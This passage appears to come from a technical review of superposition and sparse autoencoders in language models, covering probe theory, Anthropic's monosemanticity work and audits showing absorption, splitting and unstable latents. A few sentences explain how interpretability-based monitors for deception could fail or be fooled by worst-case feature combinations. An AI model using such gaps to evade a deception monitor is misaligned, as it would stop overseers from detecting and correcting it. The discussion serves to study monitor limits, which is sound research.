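So the prediction holds in toy networks, but this is weak evidence about large language models, whose experts are far bigger and whose features nobody can count. Less superposition wouldn't necessarily make their neurons readable either. Chaudhari and colleagues call features "monosemantic" if they don't overlap, but such features can still fail to line up with individual neurons.

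### How a sparse autoencoder works

The second option starts from activation vectors and looks for the directions that produced them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers often call it a feature, although it is only a candidate for one.

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and record the activation vectors of one layer. For each vector **h**, the encoder computes how active every latent is:

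*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **h** + *b*ᵢ)

The inner product with **e**ᵢ measures how far **h** points in a certain direction, and the bias *b*ᵢ sets a threshold. The ReLU switches the latent off when the result is below zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from the active latents:

**ĥ** = **c** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Here **d**ᵢ is the direction of latent *i*, and **c** is a constant vector. The weights **e**ᵢ and **d**ᵢ and the biases are all learned. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, train them to minimise the average of

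|**h** − **ĥ**|² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ|**d**ᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activity of the latents, which favours leaving most of them at zero. The penalty includes the length of **d**ᵢ because training could otherwise lower it by making every *f*ᵢ tiny and every direction very long. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction.

In the earlier example of three features in a plane, French had the direction (0.71, 0.71), computer code (−0.71, 0.71) and lists (0, 1). An English list without code gives a false reading of 0.71 for French. An encoder can remove this false reading by computing ReLU(3.41*r* − 2.41), where *r* is the reading. A French text, with *r* = 1, scores 1, and the English list scores 0. But a text with half as much French also scores 0, so the threshold that removes interference also removes weak features.

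The penalty can also lead to the wrong answer. A French text with code gives the vector (0, 1.41). The decoder can rebuild this vector exactly from French and code, with a total activity of 2, or from an unusually strong "list", with an activity of 1.41. The penalty is smaller for the second, which is wrong. As before, the method relies on such combinations being rare. The penalty also makes the activity of correct latents slightly too low. For a lone feature with strength 1 and a direction of length 1, the loss is smallest when the latent's activity is 1 − λ/2.

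Bricken and colleagues chose the autoencoder over stronger methods for finding sparse sums, partly because it can train on billions of vectors. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot use. An MLP layer has much the same structure as the encoder, so the model can probably use the features that the encoder finds.

The researcher has to choose the number of latents in advance, and no measurement shows which number is right. Templeton and colleagues found that the training loss fell steadily as they used more computation to train more latents for longer, but they consider the loss only a rough guide to how readable the latents are. Having a million latents does not prove that the model has a million features, because the researcher sets that number whatever the layer contains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, credits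 sparse autoencoders with recovering millions of features but describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

The latents are unlabelled, so people or another language model read the passages on which a latent is most active and propose a description. To check the description carefully, researchers also look at weaker activations, because of what went wrong with the SoLU test. They then change the latent's value while the model runs to see whether the output changes in a way that fits the description.

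### A model with one layer, 2023

Bricken and colleagues, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, which they call roughly the simplest language model that they "profoundly don't understand". They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on eight billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 latents in most detail.

Many latents corresponded to a recognisable property of the text. Latents for particular kinds of character sequence, such as Arabic script or DNA, were some of the easiest to test, because a simple program can check whether the text is of that kind. Bricken and colleagues show that several latents are specific, affect the model's output as expected and do not match any single neuron. They also argue that the typical latent is interpretable and that the latents together explain a meaningful part of what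 the MLP layer does.

They also found similar latents in different models, which suggests that the latents reflect more than the quirks of one training run. Still, they left open whether a model is made of such features or the features are just a convenient description.

Training the autoencoder on more data made the latents sharper. Some latents stopped responding to anything during training, so the researchers regularly reset these to match vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. They also looked for a simple measure of whether an autoencoder had worked, like test loss for most networks, but found no satisfactory one.

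### Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024

This result came from a one-layer model, and it was unclear whether it would hold for a useful one. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream also has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer, so training needed less compute.

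| Latents | Share inactive on 10 million tokens | Latents left |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| about 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| about 34 million | 65% | about 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors.

Many latents were surprisingly abstract. One responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others respond to both code with security holes and discussions of such holes. To check the labels of some simple latents, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to rate from 0 to 3 how well the text at each activation fitted the label. They chose latents that were easy to describe, so the ratings don't show how well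 labels fit the average latent.

They also found latents related to deception, power-seeking, flattery, bias and dangerous content such as biological weapons. When they clamped a latent (held it at a chosen value while the model ran), the output often changed as the latent's label suggested. This is good evidence that the directions have some causal role, but it does not show that clamping can reliably control a model. Later steering benchmarks tested whether it can.

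Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of such latents. A model that can follow a novel needs to represent lies, so a latent for lying doesn't show that the model is lying. A monitor would have to distinguish lying from representing a lie.

The list is also incomplete, as they state in the abstract. They found that the rarer a concept is, the larger the autoencoder must be to have a separate latent for it, and a model like Claude stores information about a vast number of rare things. The autoencoders also left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and that percentage alone is not enough to tell whether the missing part matters. They add that they have no rigorous way to check whether the latents faithfully capture what the model computes.

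The inactive latents are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Most of them are probably useless, and the researchers expected better training to reduce their number. But a latent for something that appears once in 100 million tokens would have only about a 10% chance of being active in their sample, so a few may have been real but very rare.

### Transcoders

A list of latents describes what a layer contains, but explaining a model also requires knowing how latents in one layer affect those in the next. This is difficult to trace through an MLP layer because a latent is usually a combination of a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, and all of them must be followed at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, address this with transcoders. A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it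 takes the MLP layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output. It can therefore replace the layer, using a few active latents in place of thousands of neurons. The connection between two latents in different layers then depends largely on how well the output direction of the first matches the input direction of the second.

The drawback is that researchers study a replacement for the model. The circuits they find may partly reflect their method rather than the model's own mechanism, which Gao and colleagues give as one reason for training sparse models directly.

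Neurons may also be a better unit of analysis than they once seemed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the latents of sparse autoencoders do, and it traces circuits through the neurons directly. Sparsity here measures how many units a circuit needs, so a circuit with few neurons can still be hard to read if each neuron has several meanings.

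### What researchers believed by mid-2024

By mid-2024, decoding looked like the more promising remedy. Anthropic had abandoned its attempts to train models without superposition, and OpenAI's sparse models were more than a year away. Researchers had scaled sparse autoencoders from a one-layer model to a commercial one in eight months, and more computation reliably lowered the autoencoders' loss. It seemed reasonable to hope that larger autoencoders would find the missing features, and that developers could then watch for dangerous ones or weaken them.

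The evidence for this was weaker than the examples suggested. Researchers had shown that many latents are readable and that some affect the output, but not that latents are the units the model uses, or that a list of them could be complete enough to show that something is absent from the model. A monitor that watches latents will miss a plan to deceive if no latent represents it. Most of the audits that tested these assumptions came later.

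## What overlap costs: the theory of reading and computing with shared directions, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, researchers have worked out how much overlapping features interfere with each other and how much a layer can compute with them. Most of their results assume that the feature directions are known, which makes the task easier than in a real language model.

### What a probe measures

A probe is a small classifier trained on activation vectors to detect a property that the researcher names in advance. The simplest kind takes the inner product of the activation vector **h** with a direction **v** and compares the result with a threshold. Shi and colleagues split this inner product into three parts. If **h** is a weighted sum of feature directions plus a remainder **r** that those features do not explain, the reading for feature *i* is

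**v** · **h** = *f*ᵢ(**v** · **w**ᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *f*ⱼ(**v** · **w**ⱼ) + **v** · **r**

The first part is the signal, the second is cross-talk, or interference from other active features, and the third is the residual. The residual can be considerable. The sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the activation vectors unexplained.

Cross-talk depends on the overlaps, and there is a limit to how small these can be. Take *n* feature directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, with *n* larger than *m*. If we square each feature's inner product with every other feature and add up the results, the total is at least

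*n*(*n* − *m*)/*m*

For five features in two dimensions, the minimum is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. The pentagon from the toy models reaches it, since the squared overlaps at each of its five corners add up to 1.5.

The proof uses the table of all inner products, including each direction's product with itself. This table has at most *m* non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to *n*. The sum of its squared entries equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when all *m* eigenvalues are equal. That minimum is *n*²/*m*, and subtracting *n* for the products of directions with themselves leaves the formula above.

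When features far outnumber the *m* dimensions they share, the average squared overlap between two features is at least about 1/*m*. Random directions already achieve this minimum, so choosing the directions deliberately can hardly lower the average. It can still control which features overlap, and give the largest overlaps to features that rarely occur together.

### How much noise this makes

As an illustration, suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions, like those of Meta's Llama 3 8B, and its features have random directions of length 1. The typical overlap between two features is then 1/√4096, or 1/64. To detect one feature, we take the inner product of the layer's activation vector with the feature's direction, and count the feature as present if the reading is above 0.5. The reading is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, plus cross-talk from the other active features.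 We assume that each of those has strength 1 and that there is no residual.

Each of these features adds or subtracts about 1/64. Because the signs are random, the contributions partly cancel, and the noise grows only with the square root of their number:

| Other active features | Standard deviation of the noise | False alarms when the feature is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | practically none |
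| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 300 | 0.27 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 16% |

The same direction can work almost perfectly on simple inputs and badly on inputs with many active features. For comparison, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token in Claude 3 Sonnet, though their strengths varied, and latents have not been shown to be features.

If a feature is present on only one token in 10,000, a false-alarm rate of 0.07% produces about seven false alarms for every correct detection. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces false alarms to about one in a million tokens, but the probe then misses about 5% of the tokens that contain the feature.

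Real features are not independent, which can help or hurt. The experiments with Wikipedia words showed that related features often point in similar directions, so errors follow associations in the training data and do not cancel like random noise.

### How a fitted probe can do better

The calculation assumes that each feature is read along its own direction, but a probe can learn to use a different one. Shi and colleagues compare the two methods for uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance. In units of one feature's variance, the smallest possible total squared error is *n*(*n* − *m*)/*m* when each feature is read along its own direction, and *n* − *m* with the best linear readout. For the pentagon, the best linear readout lowers the error from 7.5 to 3.

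For evenly spread directions, the best readout is the old one multiplied by *m*/*n*, here 2/5. This reduces the average error by making every reading smaller, but it does not change which inputs score highest, so a detector with its threshold adjusted to match would make the same mistakes.

A probe makes fewer errors when its direction is turned away from the features that cause most of them. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, French had the direction (0.71, 0.71), computer code (−0.71, 0.71) and lists (0, 1). An English list scores a false 0.71 along the French direction. A probe with the direction (1.41, 0) removes this error because it gives French a score of 1 and lists a score of 0. But it gives code a score of −1, so a French text with code scores 0 and the probe misses the French. The new probe therefore makes fewer errors overall if lists are common and code is rare.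 It is also 1.41 times as long as the French direction, so it can amplify the residual.

A probe has far more room to avoid cross-talk in 4,096 dimensions. If the same 1,000 features caused the cross-talk on every input, a probe could be perpendicular to all of them and would only need to be about 15% longer to keep its signal at full strength. But if each input has a different 1,000 active features out of a million, no single direction can be perpendicular to them all. A probe can therefore do very well on text like its training data and much worse on text that activates other features.

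### Where a feature is stored and where to read it

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that people often combine under the linear representation hypothesis: that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, and that each feature's strength can be recovered by taking an inner product with a probe vector. Accurate recovery requires each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but those directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular to one another.

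An artificial construction shows how far a feature's direction can be from the direction of the probe that reads it. It starts with nearly perpendicular feature directions and uses the same directions as probes. It then adds three times a fixed vector to every feature direction, and three times a second fixed vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe. Any two features now have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while each feature has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with its own probe. The readings are still accurate if the original directions were close enough to perpendicular.

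If all the feature directions and probes have lengths close to 1 and the errors are tiny, each probe must point almost the same way as its feature. Longer vectors allow the two to point in different directions, and nothing guarantees lengths close to 1 in a trained model. Sparse autoencoders also learn one direction for detecting a latent and another for rebuilding the activation vector. Garg and colleagues note that this has caused confusion about which is the "true" feature, and in their framework a feature has both. A good probe direction is therefore not necessarily the right direction to add when steering a model.

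### How wide a layer must be

Garg and colleagues also ask how many dimensions a layer needs so that a fixed set of probes can read all *n* features. They require the error to stay below ε on every input with at most *k* active features, each with a strength between −1 and 1.

One way to guarantee this is to keep every overlap below ε/*k*, because the error then stays below ε even if all *k* active features push a reading in the same direction. By their calculation, random directions achieve this with about 4*k*² ln(*n*)/ε² dimensions. The required number of dimensions grows only logarithmically with the number of features, so a layer can store exponentially many, but it grows with the square of the number of active features.

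Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of directions and probes can avoid the square by much. The width must grow at least in proportion to (*k*²/log *k*) log(*n*/*k*). Their proof uses the fact that a table of overlaps between *n* probes and *n* features in *m* dimensions has a rank of at most *m*. If *m* is too small, every large group of features must contain a pair that interferes noticeably. A theorem about graphs then implies that some probe has noticeable overlaps with at least 2*k* features. At least *k* of these overlaps have the same sign, and an input with *k* of the corresponding features makes the error too large.

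Adding a bias and a ReLU does not help much with this. If the task is to tell whether a feature is present or absent, the same bound on the width applies, because an increasing function such as the ReLU cannot change the order of the readings. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder also applies a bias and a ReLU to linear readings. In the earlier example of two features stored in opposite directions, the ReLU readout did much better than any linear one at estimating a feature's strength, but it isn't needed to detect the feature. A threshold of 0.5 on the plain linear reading detects the first feature correctly on all inputs except the 0.25% that contain both.

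Sparse optimisation needs far fewer dimensions than linear probes. One method, basis pursuit, picks the list of feature strengths with the smallest total absolute strength among those that would exactly produce the observed vector. With suitable directions, including most random ones, it recovers every combination of *k* active features out of *n* exactly, at a width that grows as *k* log(*n*/*k*), as in compressed sensing. Ignoring the logarithms, ten times as many active features require about 100 times the width for linear probes and ten times the width for basis pursuit.

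The basic guarantee assumes there is no residual. The method also takes many steps, whereas a neuron in the next layer computes one inner product, adds a bias and applies its nonlinear function. Linear probes are therefore closer to what the next layer can use immediately. No method can separate two combinations of features that give the same vector. For example, three equally strong features 120 degrees apart cancel to zero, which is also the vector when no features are active.

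The guarantees also require many dimensions. For a million features and an allowed error of 0.5, the formula for random directions gives about 22,000 dimensions with ten active features and 2.2 million with 100. The second figure is useless, since a million dimensions would be enough to give every feature its own. Yet in the illustration above, 4,096 dimensions kept false alarms to 0.07% with 100 other active features. The guarantee requires more because it must cover the worst combination of features, in which all the overlaps add up instead of partly cancelling. The average case is a better guide for ordinary text, but someone trying to fool a monitor can search for the worst combinations.

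Making the activations larger would not help, because it magnifies the signal and the interference by the same factor (*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, 2026).

### Why computing costs more than storing

A layer that only passes features on can store exponentially many of them. To be useful, a network also has to combine features into new ones, such as "this text is in French and contains code". Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, show that combining features takes a much larger network than storing them. Their networks take yes-or-no features, only a few of which are active, and compute *N* new ones. Each new feature is the AND of two particular input features, meaning that it is present when both of them are.

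For a fixed number of active features, storing *N* features takes a number of dimensions proportional to log *N*. Computing them takes at least about √(*N* log *N*) neurons, so a layer of *m* neurons can compute at most about *m*²/log *m* features. Doubling the number of features adds a fixed number of dimensions needed to store them, but increases the number of neurons needed to compute them by more than 40%.

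Suppose one network design must be able to deliver its *N* outputs in any order, depending only on its weights. The weights must then specify one of *N*! orders, which takes about *N* log₂ *N* bits, or 18.5 million bits for a million outputs. A square weight matrix for *m* neurons has *m*² entries, so if each entry holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, *m*² must grow at least as fast as *N* log *N*. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that make some mistakes. For inputs with at most two active features, they also describe a network that produces the outputs without errors using about √*N* log *N* neurons, which is close to the minimum.

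The limit applies to a design that must handle every task of this kind. A single task can need a much smaller network. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that computes the AND of every pair of *n* features, which is 499,500 pairs for 1,000 features. The number of neurons grows only like √*n*, apart from logarithmic factors, even when the input features are themselves in superposition. The layer needs no bits to specify which outputs to compute, because it always computes all of them.

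In the simplest version, each neuron receives a random selection of the input features and has a bias of −1, so it stays at zero unless at least two of its inputs are active. To find out whether a text is in French and contains code, one averages the neurons that receive both features. All of these neurons are active if both features are present. If only French is present, a neuron is active only if the text contains another of its inputs, which is rare when features are sparse. Every AND is therefore spread over several neurons, each of which contributes to many ANDs.

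These results concern very large networks. Shi and colleagues calculate that one logarithmic factor in the simplest version comes to about 25 billion for a million features, so the formulas are of little use for estimating the size of a practical layer. The results still suggest why polysemantic neurons might persist even in a wide model. *Compressed Computation* (2025) interprets the gap between storing and computing as a sign that models are under strong pressure to compute with as few neurons as possible.

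### Random layers and what a probe's score means

Hänni and colleagues also prove that an untrained layer can make these ANDs readable. If the layer has enough neurons with random weights, a suitable linear readout can recover the AND of any two input features.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose each neuron adds or subtracts every input feature at random and then applies a ReLU. One group of neurons gives French and code the same sign, and the other gives them opposite signs. If a text has both features and no others, neurons in the first group output 2 or 0, with an average of 1, and those in the second output 0. If it has only one of the two features, both groups average ½. The first group's average minus the second's is therefore 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Other active features add noise, but with enough neurons the AND is still readable.

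A probe for "French and contains code" could thus succeed even if the model never uses this combination. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Marks (2024) found that probes on language models can detect whether exactly one of two arbitrary properties is present. This "exclusive or" equals the sum of the two properties minus twice their AND, so linear probes can read it whenever they can read both properties and their AND.

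A high probe score does not show that the model uses the feature, and Hänni and colleagues give the same warning about the latents of sparse autoencoders. Showing that the model uses a feature requires an intervention, such as clamping a latent. Whether the model uses the feature may not matter for a filter, because a signal that reliably accompanies dangerous requests is useful either way.

A low score is also weak evidence that a model lacks some knowledge, unless the researcher has tried other decoders and other ways of defining the property. Another decoder may recover a feature that no linear probe can read, as the two opposite features showed. The researcher may also have probed for the wrong property, as happened with black and white pieces in the Othello model.

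High probe accuracy also does not guarantee that the next layer can use a feature. Hänni and colleagues show that a probe can separate two features perfectly, but by such a small margin that no MLP layer can make their AND linearly readable. A network that computes over many layers must keep its errors small or correct them. In GPT-2, small changes to an activation vector often barely affect the output, which Hänni and colleagues regard as weak evidence of error correction.

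### Does interference explain why larger models do better?

A language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, roughly as a power of its size. Liu, Liu and Gore propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) that interference is an important reason. If the average squared overlap is about 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width, and the loss comes mainly from these overlaps, doubling the width should halve that part of the loss.

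They tested this in a version of the ReLU output model with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. By changing the weight decay, they made the network store either only the most common features or nearly all of them. When it stored only the common ones, the loss came from the features it dropped, so how the loss fell depended on how common those features were. When it stored nearly all of them in superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/*m* for a wide range of frequencies, and faster if the frequencies dropped very steeply from common features to rare ones.

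Liu and colleagues then studied four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token directions in the output layer fell roughly as 1/*m*. The loss, excluding a part that doesn't depend on model size, fell as 1/*m* to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. The published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are slightly below the predicted value of 1.

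This fits the theory but does not establish it. Liu and colleagues measured overlaps only in the output layer, and the squared overlaps of 1/*m* they found there are not surprising, because random directions would have them too. Wider models are also usually deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that extra depth should lower the loss. They argue that the effects of width and depth are probably of similar size, and expect depth to matter more in models with over 70 billion parameters. A better test would change the amount of superposition in language models of the same width and depth, and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

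If the theory is right, it is bad news for attempts to train more readable models. Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition so that small models can match larger ones, whereas someone who wants to read single neurons would discourage it.

### Does interference make networks easy to fool?

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. Such inputs exist for nearly all neural networks, and an example made for one network often causes errors in another.

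Superposition offers a simple explanation. In the illustration with 4,096 dimensions, suppose 1,000 features each change by 0.05. If the signs of the changes are random, they typically move the reading of another feature by about 0.02. If every sign is chosen to raise that reading, they raise it by about 0.6, enough to cross the threshold of 0.5. The changes would look like meaningless noise to a person, because the altered features are related to the target only by the overlap between their directions.

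Elhage and colleagues used their 2022 toy models to test whether superposition makes networks more vulnerable to small changes in their input, limiting the changes to a tenth of the size of an average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition, because there are other convincing explanations.

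Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the best evidence for the mechanism. They trained small networks that compressed each input into fewer dimensions than there were classes, then decided which class had the most evidence. They used the class directions to predict the most damaging small change to the input. Changes found by a standard search procedure had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted change.

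The experiment also explains why attacks carry over between networks. An attack on one network worked on another 5% of the time when the data allowed the networks to arrange their classes differently, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced similar arrangements. With as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The layer was also wider in this last comparison, so the result does not fully isolate the effect of overlap.

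Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient, but not necessary, to make a network vulnerable to attack. In image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output, successful attacks also followed the overlaps between classes, and they did so more closely when the layer was narrower. This evidence, too, concerns overlaps in the output layer, not in the intermediate layers.

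Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and call superposition at least one cause of adversarial examples. In their toy models, an estimate of features per dimension had a correlation of about 0.99 with vulnerability. Their evidence for ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, was indirect. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately. Fewer overlapping features would explain this, but so would other differences that make activations easier to reconstruct. Shi and colleagues also cite Bereska and colleagues (2025), who estimated the number of features differently and found that it can rise when training makes a network more robust.

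## What audits of sparse autoencoders found, 2024 to 2026

A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of directions, but researchers can't compare them with a language model's true features because nobody knows what those are. From 2024, researchers used indirect checks instead. They tested concepts that a simple program can verify, such as the first letter of a word, studied models trained on board games, and compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones.

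### Absorption

A latent that seems to track a concept can fail to activate on some inputs that contain that concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty.

Suppose the features "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" have perpendicular directions **w**₁ and **w**₂ of length 1. The word "short" has both features, so its activation vector is **w**₁ + **w**₂. Other words that start with S have the vector **w**₁, and all remaining words have the zero vector. Suppose also that 10% of tokens are "short" and 20% are other words that start with S.

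The obvious solution has one latent for each feature. Both are active on "short", and only the S latent is active on other S-words, so the average total activity is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4.

If the direction of the "short" latent changes to **w**₁ + **w**₂, that latent can rebuild the vector for "short" alone. The S latent's encoder also changes, to the inner product with **w**₁ − **w**₂, which is 1 for other S-words and 0 for "short". The reconstruction is still perfect, but the average activity falls to 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3, which lowers the penalty. The S latent no longer activates on "short", even though the word starts with S.

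Training can reach this solution gradually, because the penalty falls steadily as the "short" latent takes over more of **w**₁. Weighting each latent's activity by the length of its direction, as Anthropic does, doesn't prevent absorption. The longer direction raises the penalty from 0.3 to about 0.34, still less than 0.4. The proof covers only this family of solutions, so it doesn't show that absorption always gives the lowest loss. But when Chanin and colleagues trained small autoencoders on data with four known features, absorption appeared if one feature occurred only with another. When the features were independent, the autoencoders recovered all four.

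They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, using autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released for it. One latent in layer 3 detects words that start with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a perfect detector scores 1). It does not activate on "short", but a latent for variants of that word does. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the S latent's similarity. But the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

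Switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the S direction from this latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the latent carries the information that "short" starts with S, although its label doesn't suggest this.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. The average rate reached about 35% in some and was higher in autoencoders with more latents or fewer active ones. The exact rates are uncertain because the tests covered only spelling and used thresholds chosen by hand, and because, as Shi and colleagues point out, there is no estimate of false positives. The measure also misses cases where several latents share the absorption, so the true rates could be higher.

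This kind of failure is bad for a safety monitor because a latent for deception could look convincing on all its strongest examples but fail to activate on one particular kind of deception.

### Splitting and merging

A concept with one latent in a small autoencoder often has several in a larger one. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. This split is harmless because both latents are easy to recognise and together they cover the concept.

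But splitting doesn't always reflect finer distinctions in the model. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025) with data that form two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed list of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best list of two, over a wide range of penalties. The extra latents fit the random spread within each cluster, so minimising the loss can favour a split even when the data contain no further clusters. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found a simple yes-or-no property spread over at least ten latents, most of which made no sense individually.

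Autoencoders with too few latents have the opposite problem. They may merge two features that often occur together into one latent, because this can lower the reconstruction error. Allowing too few active latents per token has a similar effect, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) conclude that many popular autoencoders do this. Merging is not always clearly a mistake. The toy networks trained on Wikipedia words also stored correlated features together, and an accurate description of them should show this.

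So there may be no right number of latents for a sparse autoencoder. *SAEBench* (2025) applied eight tests to more than 200 sparse autoencoders. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and made the latents easier to describe, but it worsened absorption in every design except Matryoshka. That design trains small lists of latents nested inside larger ones, so that the small lists keep the general concepts.

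Leask and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, asked whether larger autoencoders learn the same latents as smaller ones, plus those the smaller ones missed. Adding latents from a larger autoencoder that were unlike any in a smaller one reduced the smaller one's error by about 10%, so the smaller one had been incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents and rebuilt 55% of the variation in them from about four components each. In earlier work of this kind, a latent for Einstein broke down into components such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A latent can therefore be a combination of concepts, and the number of latents in an autoencoder affects which combinations get their own latent.

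### Different random starts

Changing only the random starting weights can also change which latents an autoencoder learns. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on the same activations from GPT-2, in the same order. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% of them or fewer. Training for ten times as long still left about 8% unstable.

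These autoencoders kept the 64 most active latents on each token and set the rest to zero. The older design, which penalises activity, was far more stable, with 0.3% of its latents unstable at a similar level of sparsity. But it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the newer design.

Individually, the unstable latents matter less than the stable ones. They are active less often and tend to respond to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable latents.

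The unstable latents are not just noise, because each run's unstable latents, taken together, cover much the same region of the space as those of other runs. If several features lie in one plane, two runs could both find the plane but describe it with different axes, so no latent in one run would match a latent in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features shared a plane. The 80 features outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

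It is less clear whether this explains most of the instability in GPT-2. The unstable latents there span the equivalent of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for stable ones, so the region they share has far more than two dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

When the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, but the latents could still score highly on how well a description fitted them. An easily described latent is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned.

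### Curved features

Some concepts don't fit a single direction. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. An autoencoder could in principle represent each circle with four latents, one for each end of the plane's two axes.

The sparsity penalty works against this. If the circle has radius 1, a point halfway between two axes has coordinates (0.71, 0.71), so latents along those axes need a total activity of 1.41 to represent it. A single latent that points straight at it needs an activity of only 1. Minimising the loss therefore favours many latents, each covering a short stretch of the circle.

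Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B with five types of autoencoder. The reconstruction of a curve kept improving as they allowed more latents, well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupies. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some latents that responded to a decade and others that responded to the last digit. Each of these latents can have an accurate label, but no single label shows that the model represents years along a curve.

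Researchers would need to find the whole group of latents, and latents in a group need not point in similar directions. For colours, days and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues could identify the groups by looking at which latents were active together, but not by comparing their directions.

### Tests with a known answer

Board games allow a more direct test, because a program can compute the exact position after every move. Shi and colleagues describe work by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who trained autoencoders on models that had learned chess or Othello from lists of moves. Their measures include coverage, which is how well single latents detect properties of the board, and board reconstruction, which is how well the latents recover the position when combining all those that were right at least 95% of the time on earlier games.

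| Chess | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best autoencoders | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoders on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The autoencoders clearly found information that the model had learned, but much less of it than the probes did. Board reconstruction was far higher than coverage, probably because many properties were spread over several latents that each covered some of the cases, which splitting and absorption would cause. The probes had labelled examples for every property, so the comparison is better evidence of what information the activations contained than of which method is better.

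Even here, high scores could be misleading. In an early layer, where probes found little information about the board, the autoencoders scored 0.52 on board reconstruction. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares, because it is often possible to guess these without knowing the position.

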